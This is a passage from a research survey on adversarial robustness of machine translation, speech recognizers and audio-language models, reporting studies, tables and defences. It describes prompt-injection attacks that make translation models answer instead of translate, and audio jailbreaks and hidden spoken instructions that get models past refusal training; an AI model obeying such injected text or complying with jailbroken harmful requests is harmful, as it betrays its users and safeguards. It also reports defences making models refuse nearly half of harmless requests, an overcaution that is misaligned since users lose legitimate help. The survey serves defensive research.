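People now often translate with general-purpose language models. These models were trained on far more misspelt text than the systems of 2017, but typing errors still affect them. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) tested models in six languages, using mistakes from a collection of over 40,000 errors that Wikipedia editors had corrected. Every model did worse on the text with errors. The mT5 models were the most robust, and model size alone did not explain the differences.

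*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) varied the share of errors from 10% to 70% and found that performance fell steadily, by an amount that depended on the task. With 10% errors, Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as they did without errors, but their performance fell more on mathematical word problems.

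Neither result measures translation quality. A model can often judge whether one sentence follows from another without understanding every word, but a translator has to convey every word. Translation may therefore be more sensitive than the first task suggests.

### Text that the model obeys instead of translating

A general-purpose language model may also follow an instruction in the source text instead of translating it, a failure researchers call prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the source text as one sequence of tokens. Dedicated translators did not fail in this way. They learned only to translate, from pairs of sentences, so they should translate "stop translating" like any other words.

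The problem of preserved meaning is easier here. The added instruction visibly changes the source, but the correct output is still clear, because the model should translate the instruction too.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, translated 817 factual questions from English into German, French, Romanian and Russian. They used mBART-50, a dedicated translation model, because it has no tendency to answer questions. They then added an instruction before each question to answer it instead of translating it.

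BLEU turned out to be useless for detecting the failure. For a question about films that are "still banned in Australia for being offensive", a good translation scored 0.23. The answer "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" scored 0.39, because it repeated more of the reference's words. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore simply counted how many outputs ended in a question mark. These are the averages over the models they tested:

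| Direction | Question alone | With the instruction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% | 27.5 |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% | 19.2 |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% | 24.5 |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% | 19.4 |

Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that models are more likely to answer when the source is in English, the language that dominates their training data. The table supports this, but the gap was already there without the attack, and the added instruction lowered the averages by about the same number of points in both directions. The averages also cover slightly different models, since two model families were tested only on translation from English. For Russian, they used the same models in both directions, and the gap without an instruction was just as large (90.3% against 70.8%).

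Larger models were not reliably more resistant. OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models came in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. In translation from English into German and French, resistance peaked at one of the two middle sizes and fell sharply at the largest. Two later OpenAI models of the same size as the largest reversed the trend, so training matters as well as scale. Llama 2 models also obeyed the instruction more often as they grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, at least when they translated into English without an example. Adding one sample translation to the prompt removed this trend. In the chat versions of Llama 2, resistance first fell with size and then rose again.

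### Dedicated systems and language models compared

Later in 2024, Miceli-Barone and Sun ran similar attacks on the systems in that year's WMT translation competition (*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*). The systems included general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, language models that competitors had fine-tuned for translation, and anonymous commercial services. Besides counting question marks, the researchers used a smaller OpenAI model to classify each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the effect of a direct instruction to answer, averaged over all language pairs.

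| System | Judged as answers, no attack | Judged as answers, attack | No final question mark, no attack | No final question mark, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 6% | 46% | 2% | 38% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 2% | 5% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 0% | 6% |
| Other competition entries | 6% | 22% | 22% | 28% |

By both measures, general-purpose models are the most likely to follow the instruction. The measures give conflicting results for the fine-tuned models. The judge labelled 26% of their outputs as answers, which is probably too high if 95% end in a question mark, since few of those can be plain answers. The judge also labelled 6% of outputs as answers when there was no instruction to follow.

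The other entries include encoder-decoder translators and systems of unknown design. Even without an attack, the judge classified only 62% of this group's outputs as translations, so many of the apparent answers may be bad translations. The group's 22% therefore does not show that dedicated translators follow instructions.

Miceli-Barone and Sun also disguised the attack as a finished translation followed by a new task, which reduced the difference between the groups. The judge labelled 39% of the general-purpose models' outputs as answers, and about 30% in each of the other groups. But 92% of the commercial services' outputs ended in a question mark, which again suggests that the judge counted too many answers.

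The results for language partly contradict the earlier study. For two language pairs without English, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, Miceli-Barone and Sun wrote the instruction either in English or in the source language. With the direct instruction, general-purpose models gave answers 23 percentage points less often when it was in English, while commercial services gave them 17 points more often. An English instruction may stand out when the source language is Czech, and so distract the model less than it would in a system that translates from English.

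Systems that translated clean text better tended to resist the attacks better, but the relationship was weak. Translation quality accounted for about 14% of the variation in how often the attacks worked.

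## Defences for speech and text models

A developer who wants to protect a model can clean the input, reject suspicious input, train the model on adversarial examples, or try to prove that small changes to the input cannot alter the output much. Each of these defences can look effective until someone tries an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) reviewed earlier defences for speech recognizers and concluded that attackers had eventually broken all of them.

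### Filters and compression

The defence that takes the least computation is to discard part of the signal. Wong and Shen tested this on Whisper's smallest English model, tiny.en, against the short sound that mutes Whisper. Audio with 16,000 samples per second contains frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and their low-pass filter removed the top of that range.

| Cut-off frequency | Clips muted by the attack | Word error rate without an attack |
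|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 57% |
| 7,500 Hz | 99.5% | 56% |
| 7,000 Hz | 35% | 56% |
| 6,500 Hz | 37% | 57% |
| 6,000 Hz | 56% | 57% |
| 5,500 Hz | 69% | 57% |
| 5,000 Hz | 55% | 56% |

The filter did not raise the error rate on clean speech, although that rate was already strangely high. At the best setting, it stopped the attack from muting about two thirds of the clips. It is hard to explain why the attack muted twice as many clips with a cut-off of 5,500 Hz as with one of 7,000 Hz, since the lower cut-off removes nearly everything the higher one does and more. Wong and Shen ran most of their tests only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

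Wong and Shen did not test the filter against an adaptive attack, which would be easy to build. The filter is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and find a sound that works below the cut-off. Yakura and Sakuma had already confined their playback attack to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. Wong and Shen also tried mu-law compression, an 8-bit coding used in telephony, and the attack still muted every clip.

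MP3 compression does a little better. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, used it as a baseline on DeepSpeech2, a later version of Baidu's design. Compression raised the word error rate on clean speech only from 8% to 9%. A targeted attack still produced nearly the whole target sentence, but its signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27 to 16 dB, which means the perturbation had about 3.5 times the amplitude. Olivier and Raj consider noise hard to notice above 20 to 25 dB, so by their threshold compression made the attack noticeable.

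### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues aimed to make attacks audible, so that people would notice them. They reasoned that nobody can rule out every attack, because an attacker can always replace the recording with a spoken command.

Their system, Dompteur, removes the parts of a recording where masking attacks hide their changes. It computes a masking threshold $H$ for each moment $n$ and frequency $k$ and keeps a component of strength $S$ only if it exceeds the threshold by a margin $m$:

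$$\text{keep}(n,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+m\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the threshold at some frequency is 44.6 dB, the filter keeps a 50 dB component when the margin is zero. With a margin of 6 dB, a component must reach 50.6 dB to be kept, so the filter deletes this one even though people could hear it. Dompteur also discards everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

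Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained the hybrid recognizer Kaldi on speech filtered in this way. With a margin of zero, the retrained recognizer had a word error rate of 6.10% on clean speech, compared with 5.90% for ordinary Kaldi. When they gave filtered speech to ordinary Kaldi, its error rate rose to 8.74%, so it had been using sounds that people cannot hear.

Their adaptive attack computed gradients through both filters. The target transcription was "send secret financial report" for all 50 recordings, each about five seconds long. For each recording, they tried four step sizes and kept the successful example with the quietest perturbation. The last column gives the mean signal-to-noise ratio of the successful examples, calculated over 16-millisecond segments.

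| System | Clean word error rate | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, masked attack | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | not stated | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | not stated | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | not stated | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
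| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This is the difference between 8.7 and −15.6 dB, so it is based on the two attacks that succeeded at a margin of 12 dB. At a margin of zero, where the defence hardly affects accuracy, every attack succeeded and the noise grew by only about 5 dB. The stricter settings offer protection but add about two errors per hundred words. In a listening test with 355 people, participants could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings and from attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

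A stronger attack might do better than the table suggests. The adaptive attack set the gradient to zero wherever the filter had deleted a component, so the gradient doesn't show the optimizer that raising the component slightly would bring it above the filter's threshold and let it reach the recognizer. The attacker could instead compute the gradient as if the filter changed nothing, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression. Eisenhofer and colleagues warn that recordings other than the 50 they used might yield successful attacks at 14 dB.

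### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into speech by gradually removing the noise. To clean a recording, the defender adds random noise, which should mask the adversarial perturbation, and then has the model remove both. Kühne and colleagues presented this defence for speech recognizers at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in 2025. They designed it for targeted attacks, which are easier to disrupt than untargeted ones.

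*TransferBreaker* tested it with the recommended settings, along with CleanUNet, an ordinary speech denoiser, against untargeted attacks at a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB. The recognizer was Whisper-medium, fine-tuned for Polish or Portuguese. The table gives word error rates.

| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
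| CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion model | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |

Diffusion more than doubled the recognizer's errors on clean speech, and the recognizer still got about half the words wrong under attack. The attacker fitted the attacks to the public version of Whisper without accounting for any cleaning, so the test did not include adaptive attacks. The comparison comes from researchers with a rival defence, and a different diffusion setting might have given a better balance between accuracy on clean speech and accuracy under attack.

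### Checking a transcript against its own beginning

A defender can also check audio for signs of tampering. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of detectors that vary the input or the recognizer and compare the outputs. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea with a detector that transcribes the first part of a clip by itself and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript.

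Suppose someone says "the meeting starts at nine tomorrow". The first half of the clip gives "the meeting starts", which matches the first three words of the full transcript. If an attacker alters the clip so that its full transcript is "open the front door", the first half may still give "the meeting starts", because the perturbation was fitted to the whole recording and half of it may have little effect. In that case, the detector compares "the meeting starts" with "open the front", finds a word error rate of 100% and raises an alarm.

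The check needs no retraining and adds only one shorter transcription. A clean clip can cause a false alarm if the cut falls in the middle of a word, so the defender has to tolerate small differences.

An attacker who knows about the check can make the beginning consistent too. Write $(x+\delta)_{1:k}$ for the first $k$ samples of the altered clip and $t_{1:k}$ for the matching part of the target sentence. The attacker then minimizes

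$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)+\ell\big(f((x+\delta)_{1:k}),\,t_{1:k}\big)$$

If the defender chooses the cut at random, the attacker can average the second term over many values of $k$. Yang and colleagues tested the check against several attacks that took it into account and reported that it still worked. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), along with twelve other published defences.

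The check would probably also miss the sound that mutes Whisper. This sound comes at the start of the recording, so the first half and the whole clip both produce empty transcripts, which match. Even a detector that works can only reject a recording. Olivier and Raj point out that recovering what the speaker said is an entirely different problem.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model itself. At each step, the developer attacks the current model and trains it to give the correct answer anyway:

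$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training is among the few image defences that have survived years of adaptive attacks. It takes a lot of computation because solving the inner maximum requires a separate attack on every training example. If each attack took an hour, as a single Carlini–Wagner attack does, one pass through LibriSpeech's 281,000 training recordings would take 32 years on one graphics card.

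Developers therefore train with much weaker attacks. According to Olivier and Raj, Sun and colleagues' early attempt in 2018 used the gradient-sign method, which gives far less protection than training with many steps. Training with ten-step attacks is now practical. In *TransferBreaker*'s experiments, each pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning of Whisper-medium and 2.91 hours with ten-step adversarial training, about seven times as long.

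Attacking text takes less computation than attacking speech, since one gradient is enough to rank every possible replacement. Ebrahimi and colleagues made their character-level translator much more robust with only about three times the usual training time. Michel and colleagues found that training on attacks that preserve the source's meaning made translators more robust without lowering their scores on clean text. The choice of attack matters, though. Translators that Belinkov and Bisk trained on artificial typing errors did not become good at handling real ones, but a character-based model trained on a mixture of both learned to handle several kinds of error at once.

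Speech recognizers have the same problem. Versions of Whisper trained only to resist added noise did poorly against Liao and colleagues' resynthesized speech.

### Protecting fine-tuned recognizers

Attacks fitted to a public recognizer can transfer to private models that organizations fine-tune from it, as Olivier and Raj found with Wav2Vec2. *TransferBreaker* presents a form of adversarial training for this situation, which minimizes

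$$\ell\big(f_t(x),y\big)+4\,\ell\big(f_t(x+\delta),y\big)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the private model, $h_t$ is the output of its encoder, and $h_b$ is the encoder output of the unchanged public model. Both outputs have $d$ values. The last term keeps the private encoder's output for the altered audio close to the public encoder's output for the original. On average, half of the training examples are perturbed using the public model alone, and the rest using both models, with the weight shifting from the public to the private one as the attack proceeds.

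The experiments covered four recognizers (two versions of Whisper, a multilingual Wav2Vec2 and Meta's MMS) in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. All attacks were untargeted, at 27 dB. The last column gives results for an adaptive attacker that copies the whole defence, trains a substitute model on other recordings and fits the perturbation to that model. The column excludes Arabic and one of the Whisper models.

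| Training | Clean | Attack fitted to the public model | Attack fitted to a defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| *TransferBreaker* | 18.9% | 27.8% | 43.1% |

Against an attacker who uses the public model as it is, the method makes 15 fewer errors per hundred words than standard adversarial training. Against the adaptive attacker, it makes two fewer. If the attacker obtains the private model's parameters, the two defences perform about equally, with word error rates between 54% and 62%.

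The last term of the formula and the mixed perturbations also slow training. One pass took 5.20 hours for Whisper-medium, 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The extra work happens only in training, so the finished recognizer runs at its usual speed. None of the experiments tested targeted attacks.

Translation services face a similar threat from attackers who train an imitation on a service's output. Wallace and colleagues proposed that the service alter some of its translations to mislead the imitation's training. This made the imitation less accurate and attacks built on it less successful, but it slowed the service and made its translations slightly worse.

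### Randomized smoothing and the trouble with voting

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and takes a vote among the outputs. If an adversarial perturbation is much smaller than the noise, noisy copies of the altered input look almost the same as noisy copies of the original, so the vote should hardly change. The method works with any model and can provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness. In 2022 Olivier and Raj called it the only strong, principled defence that anyone had adapted to speech recognition.

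Voting is simple for an image classifier, where a thousand noisy copies of an image might produce 900 votes for "panda" and 100 for "gibbon". Transcripts of whole sentences rarely match exactly. When Olivier and Raj ran DeepSpeech2 on 100 noisy copies of a recording, they typically got 100 different transcripts, so a majority vote amounts to picking one at random.

One defence transcribes several noisy copies of the audio and votes on each word rather than on whole sentences. It uses ROVER, a 1997 program for combining the output of several recognizers. Suppose the copies give "turn on the light", "turn off the light" and "turn on a light". A vote on whole sentences would tie, with one vote each. ROVER lines up the transcripts by the time at which each word occurs, then picks the most common word at each position, which gives "turn on the light".

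The table shows word error rates on speech without an attack, after adding the stronger of the two noise levels they used.

| DeepSpeech2 with noise added | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| One transcript | 63% |
| Majority vote over 100 sentences | 69% |
| Average of the symbol scores from 100 runs | 62% |
| Word-level vote over 16 transcripts | 50% |
| One transcript, after training on noisy speech | 16% |
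| Word-level vote over 16 transcripts, after training on noisy speech | 12% |

Without noise, the unmodified model had an error rate of 9.7%. Training on noisy speech matters far more than the vote. For models that cannot be retrained, Olivier and Raj removed part of the noise with a standard speech-enhancement filter before transcription. Combined with the vote, this lowered the error rate to 26%.

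They then attacked the defended models with full knowledge of the defence. Each gradient was an average over 16 noisy copies, because the gradient for a single copy depends too much on chance. In the table, "weak" and "strong" refer to the added noise, and all the smoothed models were trained on noisy speech. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio at which a targeted attack at least largely succeeded, so lower values mean a better defence.

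| DeepSpeech2 | No attack | Untargeted, 35 dB | Untargeted, 25 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Weak noise with voting | 9% | 31% | 59% | 14 dB |
| Strong noise, single transcript | 19% | 35% | 64% | 8 dB |
| Strong noise with voting | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |

The last two rows show that voting removes about a quarter of the errors on clean speech but makes little difference under attack. The protection comes mainly from the noise and the training.

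Olivier and Raj conclude that their defence succeeds against all attacks with inaudible noise. The results support this for targeted attacks, which needed a perturbation that listeners would clearly hear, but the claim is too strong for untargeted attacks. At 35 dB, a level Olivier and Raj elsewhere describe as imperceptible, the untargeted attack more than tripled the best model's error rate, from 9% to 31%.

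### Smoothing Whisper

Whisper copes well with random noise and so seems a natural candidate for smoothing without retraining. *There is more than one kind of robustness* gives results for the base model under untargeted attacks:

| Standard deviation of the added noise | No attack | 40 dB | 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

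The smaller amount of noise removed most of the attack's effect but nearly tripled the errors on ordinary speech. More noise was worse in every column. If all errors matter equally, smoothing at 0.02 reduces total errors under 40 dB attacks only when more than about one recording in ten is adversarial, because it adds 6.2 errors per hundred words on clean speech and prevents 59 on attacked speech. A service that transcribes private meetings will rarely receive such a high share of adversarial recordings, but a content filter that people try to evade might.

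It is unclear whether the attack on Whisper averaged its gradients over the added noise. If it did not, an adaptive attacker would do better than the table suggests.

### What the guarantee covers

For an image classifier, smoothing comes with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the vote. Olivier and Raj extended this to transcripts by replacing the exact answer with a tolerance. Take a sentence $s$ and an error rate $k$, and suppose that the noisy recognizer's transcript of $x$ stays within word error rate $k$ of $s$ with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, the transcript of $x+\delta$ stays within that tolerance more than half the time, where

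$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

With $\sigma=0.02$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 0.02 × 2.33, or about 0.047. Over a three-second clip of 48,000 samples, the added noise has a Euclidean norm of about $0.02\sqrt{48{,}000}=4.4$, or 94 times the radius. If the noise is 10 dB quieter than the speech, the certificate covers only perturbations with a signal-to-noise ratio above roughly 50 dB. Raising $p$ to 0.9999 lowers this threshold to about 45 dB. The attacks on Whisper at 35 and 40 dB are therefore well outside the guarantee, even though smoothing reduced their effect in practice.

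The comparison is worse for longer clips because a perturbation at a fixed loudness has a larger Euclidean norm the longer it lasts, while $R$ depends only on $\sigma$ and $p$.

No one has computed such certificates for a large recognizer in these experiments either. A useful estimate of $p$ takes tens of thousands of runs per sentence, and Olivier and Raj could do only 16. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the sentence $s$ is correct, because $s$ is the recognizer's own output.

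Attacks designed around human hearing fall even further outside the ball of certified perturbations. The masked attack on ordinary Kaldi had a mean signal-to-noise ratio of 8.7 dB. At that level, a perturbation is about 110 times as large as the certified radius in the example above. Covering it would require smoothing noise 110 times as strong, which would drown out the speech completely. Resynthesized speech can sound much the same as the original even when the difference between the two waveforms has more energy than the original itself, so no ball small enough to be useful contains it.

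### Certificates for replaced words

In text, a defender can list the changes that should not affect the model's output. Each word gets a set of permitted synonyms, and a robustness certificate has to cover every combination. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word, plus the original word, has $6^{20}$ versions, or about $3.7\times10^{15}$, which is too many to test individually.

Interval bound propagation avoids the enumeration. It computes the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network can take over all permitted replacements, and passes these ranges from layer to layer. Here is the simplest case, a classifier that adds up a score for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero:

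| Word | Its score | Scores of its synonyms | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2.0 | 1.5, 2.4 | 1.5 |
| slow | −0.7 | −0.2, −1.1 | −1.1 |
| ending | 0.1 | 0.2, −0.1 | −0.1 |

The lowest possible total is 0.3, so all 27 versions of the review are classified as positive, and proving this takes only nine scores. In a deep network, the ranges grow wider at each layer, until they may include values that no real sentence produces. Developers therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow.

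*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a film review classifier that was right on 75% of reviews even when an attacker replaced words with synonyms of their choice. A normally trained classifier got 8% right under the same attack.

Researchers built these certificates for classifiers because a classifier's correct answer stays the same when a synonym replaces a word. When "film" becomes "movie" in a translation model's input, a different German sentence may be just as good, so a proof that the output never changes would be stricter than anyone wants. It is also harder to calculate, because the same token has to score highest at every step. If each of 20 steps passed independently 95% of the time, all of them would pass only 36% of the time. Once one step fails, the later steps start from a different sentence, and the ranges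 have to cover that too.

Olivier and Raj's certificate offers a way around this because it accepts any output close enough to a reference. It is related to center smoothing, Kumar and Goldstein's method for any output with a measure of distance. Using it for translation would require a distance that is small exactly when two sentences mean the same thing, and neither BLEU nor chrF comes close to meeting that requirement.

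### Lessons from image defences

The most useful thing that carried over from images is the habit of testing a defence against someone who knows how it works. Three of the defences above met attackers both with and without that knowledge:

| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues, margin 0 dB | No successful attacks | 50 of 50 successful |
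| Training only on perturbations from the public model (*TransferBreaker*, Whisper-medium, Polish) | 22% word error rate | 58% with a substitute model, 66% with full access |
| Olivier and Raj, strong noise with voting, 35 dB | 29% word error rate | 34% word error rate |

The first two look nearly solved in the middle column. Smoothing lost much less, which is better evidence for it than its low error rate against an unaware attacker. The second row also shows why the full TransferBreaker method mixes in gradients from the private model. Training on the public model's perturbations alone gave slightly better results against the unaware attacker (22% compared with 24%) but much worse ones against the aware attacker (58% compared with 44%).

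Image researchers had also found that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy. *TransferBreaker* cites accuracies on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, of 88% for the best ordinary classifiers and 77% for the best robust ones, which fall to 58% under attack. Nearly every speech defence here also lowers accuracy. The exceptions, with the smallest losses, are Dompteur's mild filter and MP3 compression.

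Using a norm to measure small changes did not carry over as well from images to speech and text. Image defences are usually designed to protect against changes whose norm is below a set limit, because a small enough change to every pixel is invisible. But audio can change a great deal without sounding different, and changing one word can change a sentence's meaning.

The same difficulty affects the output. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a speech defence can lower the word error rate and still leave an error that changes the meaning. Dropping "not" from a 20-word sentence gives a word error rate of 5%, so a certificate with a tolerance of 10% would allow it.

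## Language models that take spoken input

An audio-language model responds to sound, whereas a speech recognizer only transcribes it. A user can ask the model a question aloud, or give it a recording and ask what is in it. Some voice assistants built on these models can also search the web or send email, so an attack may change what the assistant does as well as what it writes.

### From sound to answer

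Many researchers have attacked Qwen2-Audio, a model from Alibaba. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two main parts, a sound encoder and a language model, which together have 8.2 billion parameters. The encoder's training started from the weights of Whisper's encoder. It produces one vector for about every 40 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second question becomes about 250 vectors. The language model then writes the answer token by token, based on these vectors and the text so far, including anything the user typed.

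A language model only accepts vectors of a fixed length, and the encoder often produces vectors of a different length. Many models therefore put a small projection layer between the encoder and the language model. The model in *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (2023) uses a single matrix to turn each vector of 1,280 numbers into one of 4,096, the length of the language model's word vectors. The result doesn't have to match the vector of any real word.

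According to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), audio-language models typically use Whisper as their encoder, although the developers of Qwen3-Omni trained their own on 20 million hours of audio. Sharing an encoder may help attackers, since perturbations that Olivier and Raj fitted to a public pre-trained network also worked on some recognizers that others had built from it.

Qwen2-Audio has no fixed boundary between a recording to analyse and an instruction to follow. If a clip contains the sound of typing and then a voice asking "What is this sound?", the model should answer the question. This means that anyone who supplies a recording can also supply instructions, much as some language models obey instructions in text they were asked to translate. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions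 hidden in audio changed the behaviour of 13 models, with average success rates of 79% to 96%.

### Judging an answer

An attack on a recognizer succeeds if the transcript matches the target. A model can comply with a harmful request in countless different wordings, so researchers need an evaluator $J$ that reads the request and the answer and outputs 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. The success rate over $n$ altered requests $\tilde x_i$ to a model $M$ is then

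$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(\tilde x_i,\,M(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the output for particular words, but this method makes mistakes. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) counted an attack as successful if the output contained a chosen toxic phrase. In one output counted as a success, the model swore at the user, then wrote that it was kidding and offered to help.

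A model may output exactly the words an attacker chose without carrying out the intended actions. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the intended words appeared in 89% of a model's outputs, but the model carried out the intended actions in only 59% of trials. It often asked the user for confirmation first.

Most researchers now use another language model as the judge and check a sample of its decisions by hand. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Cohen's kappa between its judge and human annotators of 0.86 for harmful compliance and 0.81 for refusals of harmless requests. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

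### Why continuous input matters

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues tested whether this training withstands optimized text and images. They compared two existing white-box text attacks, which could choose up to 30 tokens of the conversation, with projected gradient descent on an image given to models that accept both images and text. The target was always a short toxic phrase.

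| Attacker controls | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 text tokens | GPT-2, not trained to chat or to refuse | 12–84% |
| 30 text tokens | LLaMA, trained to chat | 1–61% |
| 30 text tokens | Vicuna, trained to chat and to avoid harmful output | 0–8% |
| An image | Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter | 100% |

The ranges cover both text attacks and two positions for the attacker's tokens, before or after the user's question. Success was higher when the tokens came after the question.

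The type of input explains much of the difference. A text attack has to search over discrete tokens, as Seq2Sick does. With an image, the attacker can compute a gradient from the answer back through the language model, the projection layer and the image encoder to every pixel, and a small step along that gradient gives another valid image. Mini GPT-4 uses Vicuna as its language model with the weights unchanged, so the same model that mostly resisted the text attacks failed every time when attacked through an image.

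The comparison is somewhat uneven because the image attacks had no real limit on the size of the change, although they needed only small changes. They also started from random noise rather than a photograph, so the results don't show whether a person would notice a change to an ordinary picture.

Vicuna's resistance to text attacks doesn't prove that no harmful input existed. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested the attacks on cases with known solutions, as He and Glass had done with dialogue models. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it may write a closing bracket if "Barack" follows "The first name [". They found such rare continuations by brute force, then tested whether the attacks could make GPT-2 produce them. The better attack solved 11% of the cases and the other 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 31% and 10%.

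Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also make trained models produce harmful output. Stronger text attacks soon followed, including one that Zou, Wang and colleagues published later in 2023.

Carlini and colleagues also expected audio inputs to create new vulnerabilities. Sound, like an image, is continuous, and in models like Qwen2-Audio, gradients can pass from the answer back to the waveform. Some other models first convert sound into discrete tokens, which blocks the gradient, but Chen and colleagues found most of these just as vulnerable. The exception was SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with over 16,300 in two of the others. Attacks made it produce the intended words in 23% to 57% of trials, depending on the attacker's goal. A small set of tokens may therefore hinder an attacker, although one model is little evidence and a small set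 also discards detail that the model could use.

### Four classes of attack on ten models

Feng and colleagues sort attacks on audio-language models into four classes. Semantic attacks change what the speaker says, while acoustic attacks change how they say it, for example their accent or emotion. Signal attacks alter the waveform, either with an optimized perturbation or with ordinary processing such as echo. Embedding attacks alter the model's internal representation of the sound.

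The researchers tested examples of the first three classes on ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests to synthetic speech and gave the models only the audio. Their signal attacks used only ordinary processing, so the results don't measure the effect of adversarial perturbations fitted to a model.

They also tried two defences. VoiceShield, a guard program based on Whisper, checks the audio and blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model. The second defence was a written instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The first four rows of the table show how often the models complied with harmful requests, averaged over all ten.

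| | No defence | Guard | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Semantic, strongest of three attacks | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Acoustic | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The acoustic attack had the highest success rate, 45.8%, but Feng and colleagues gave the acoustic and signal attacks 20 tries per request and counted a success if any of them worked, while each semantic attack had only one try. If every try had the same independent chance of success, about 3% per try would be enough to reach 45.8%. The acoustic attack took 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 for the strongest semantic attack and 3 for an unaltered request, including the time to prepare the audio and judge the answers.

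The acoustic class changes the language of a request as well as the speaker's accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. The attack translated requests into nine other languages, and only 283 of its 2,000 clips were in English. The models may have complied partly because their refusal training works less well in other languages. Translation could also explain why the guard had little effect on this attack, although Feng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of voices.

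Both defences made the models refuse more harmless requests. The written instruction protected much better than the guard, but with it the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests, 29 percentage points more than without a defence. Some of the harmless requests probably touched on sensitive subjects, so the refusal rate may be lower in everyday use.

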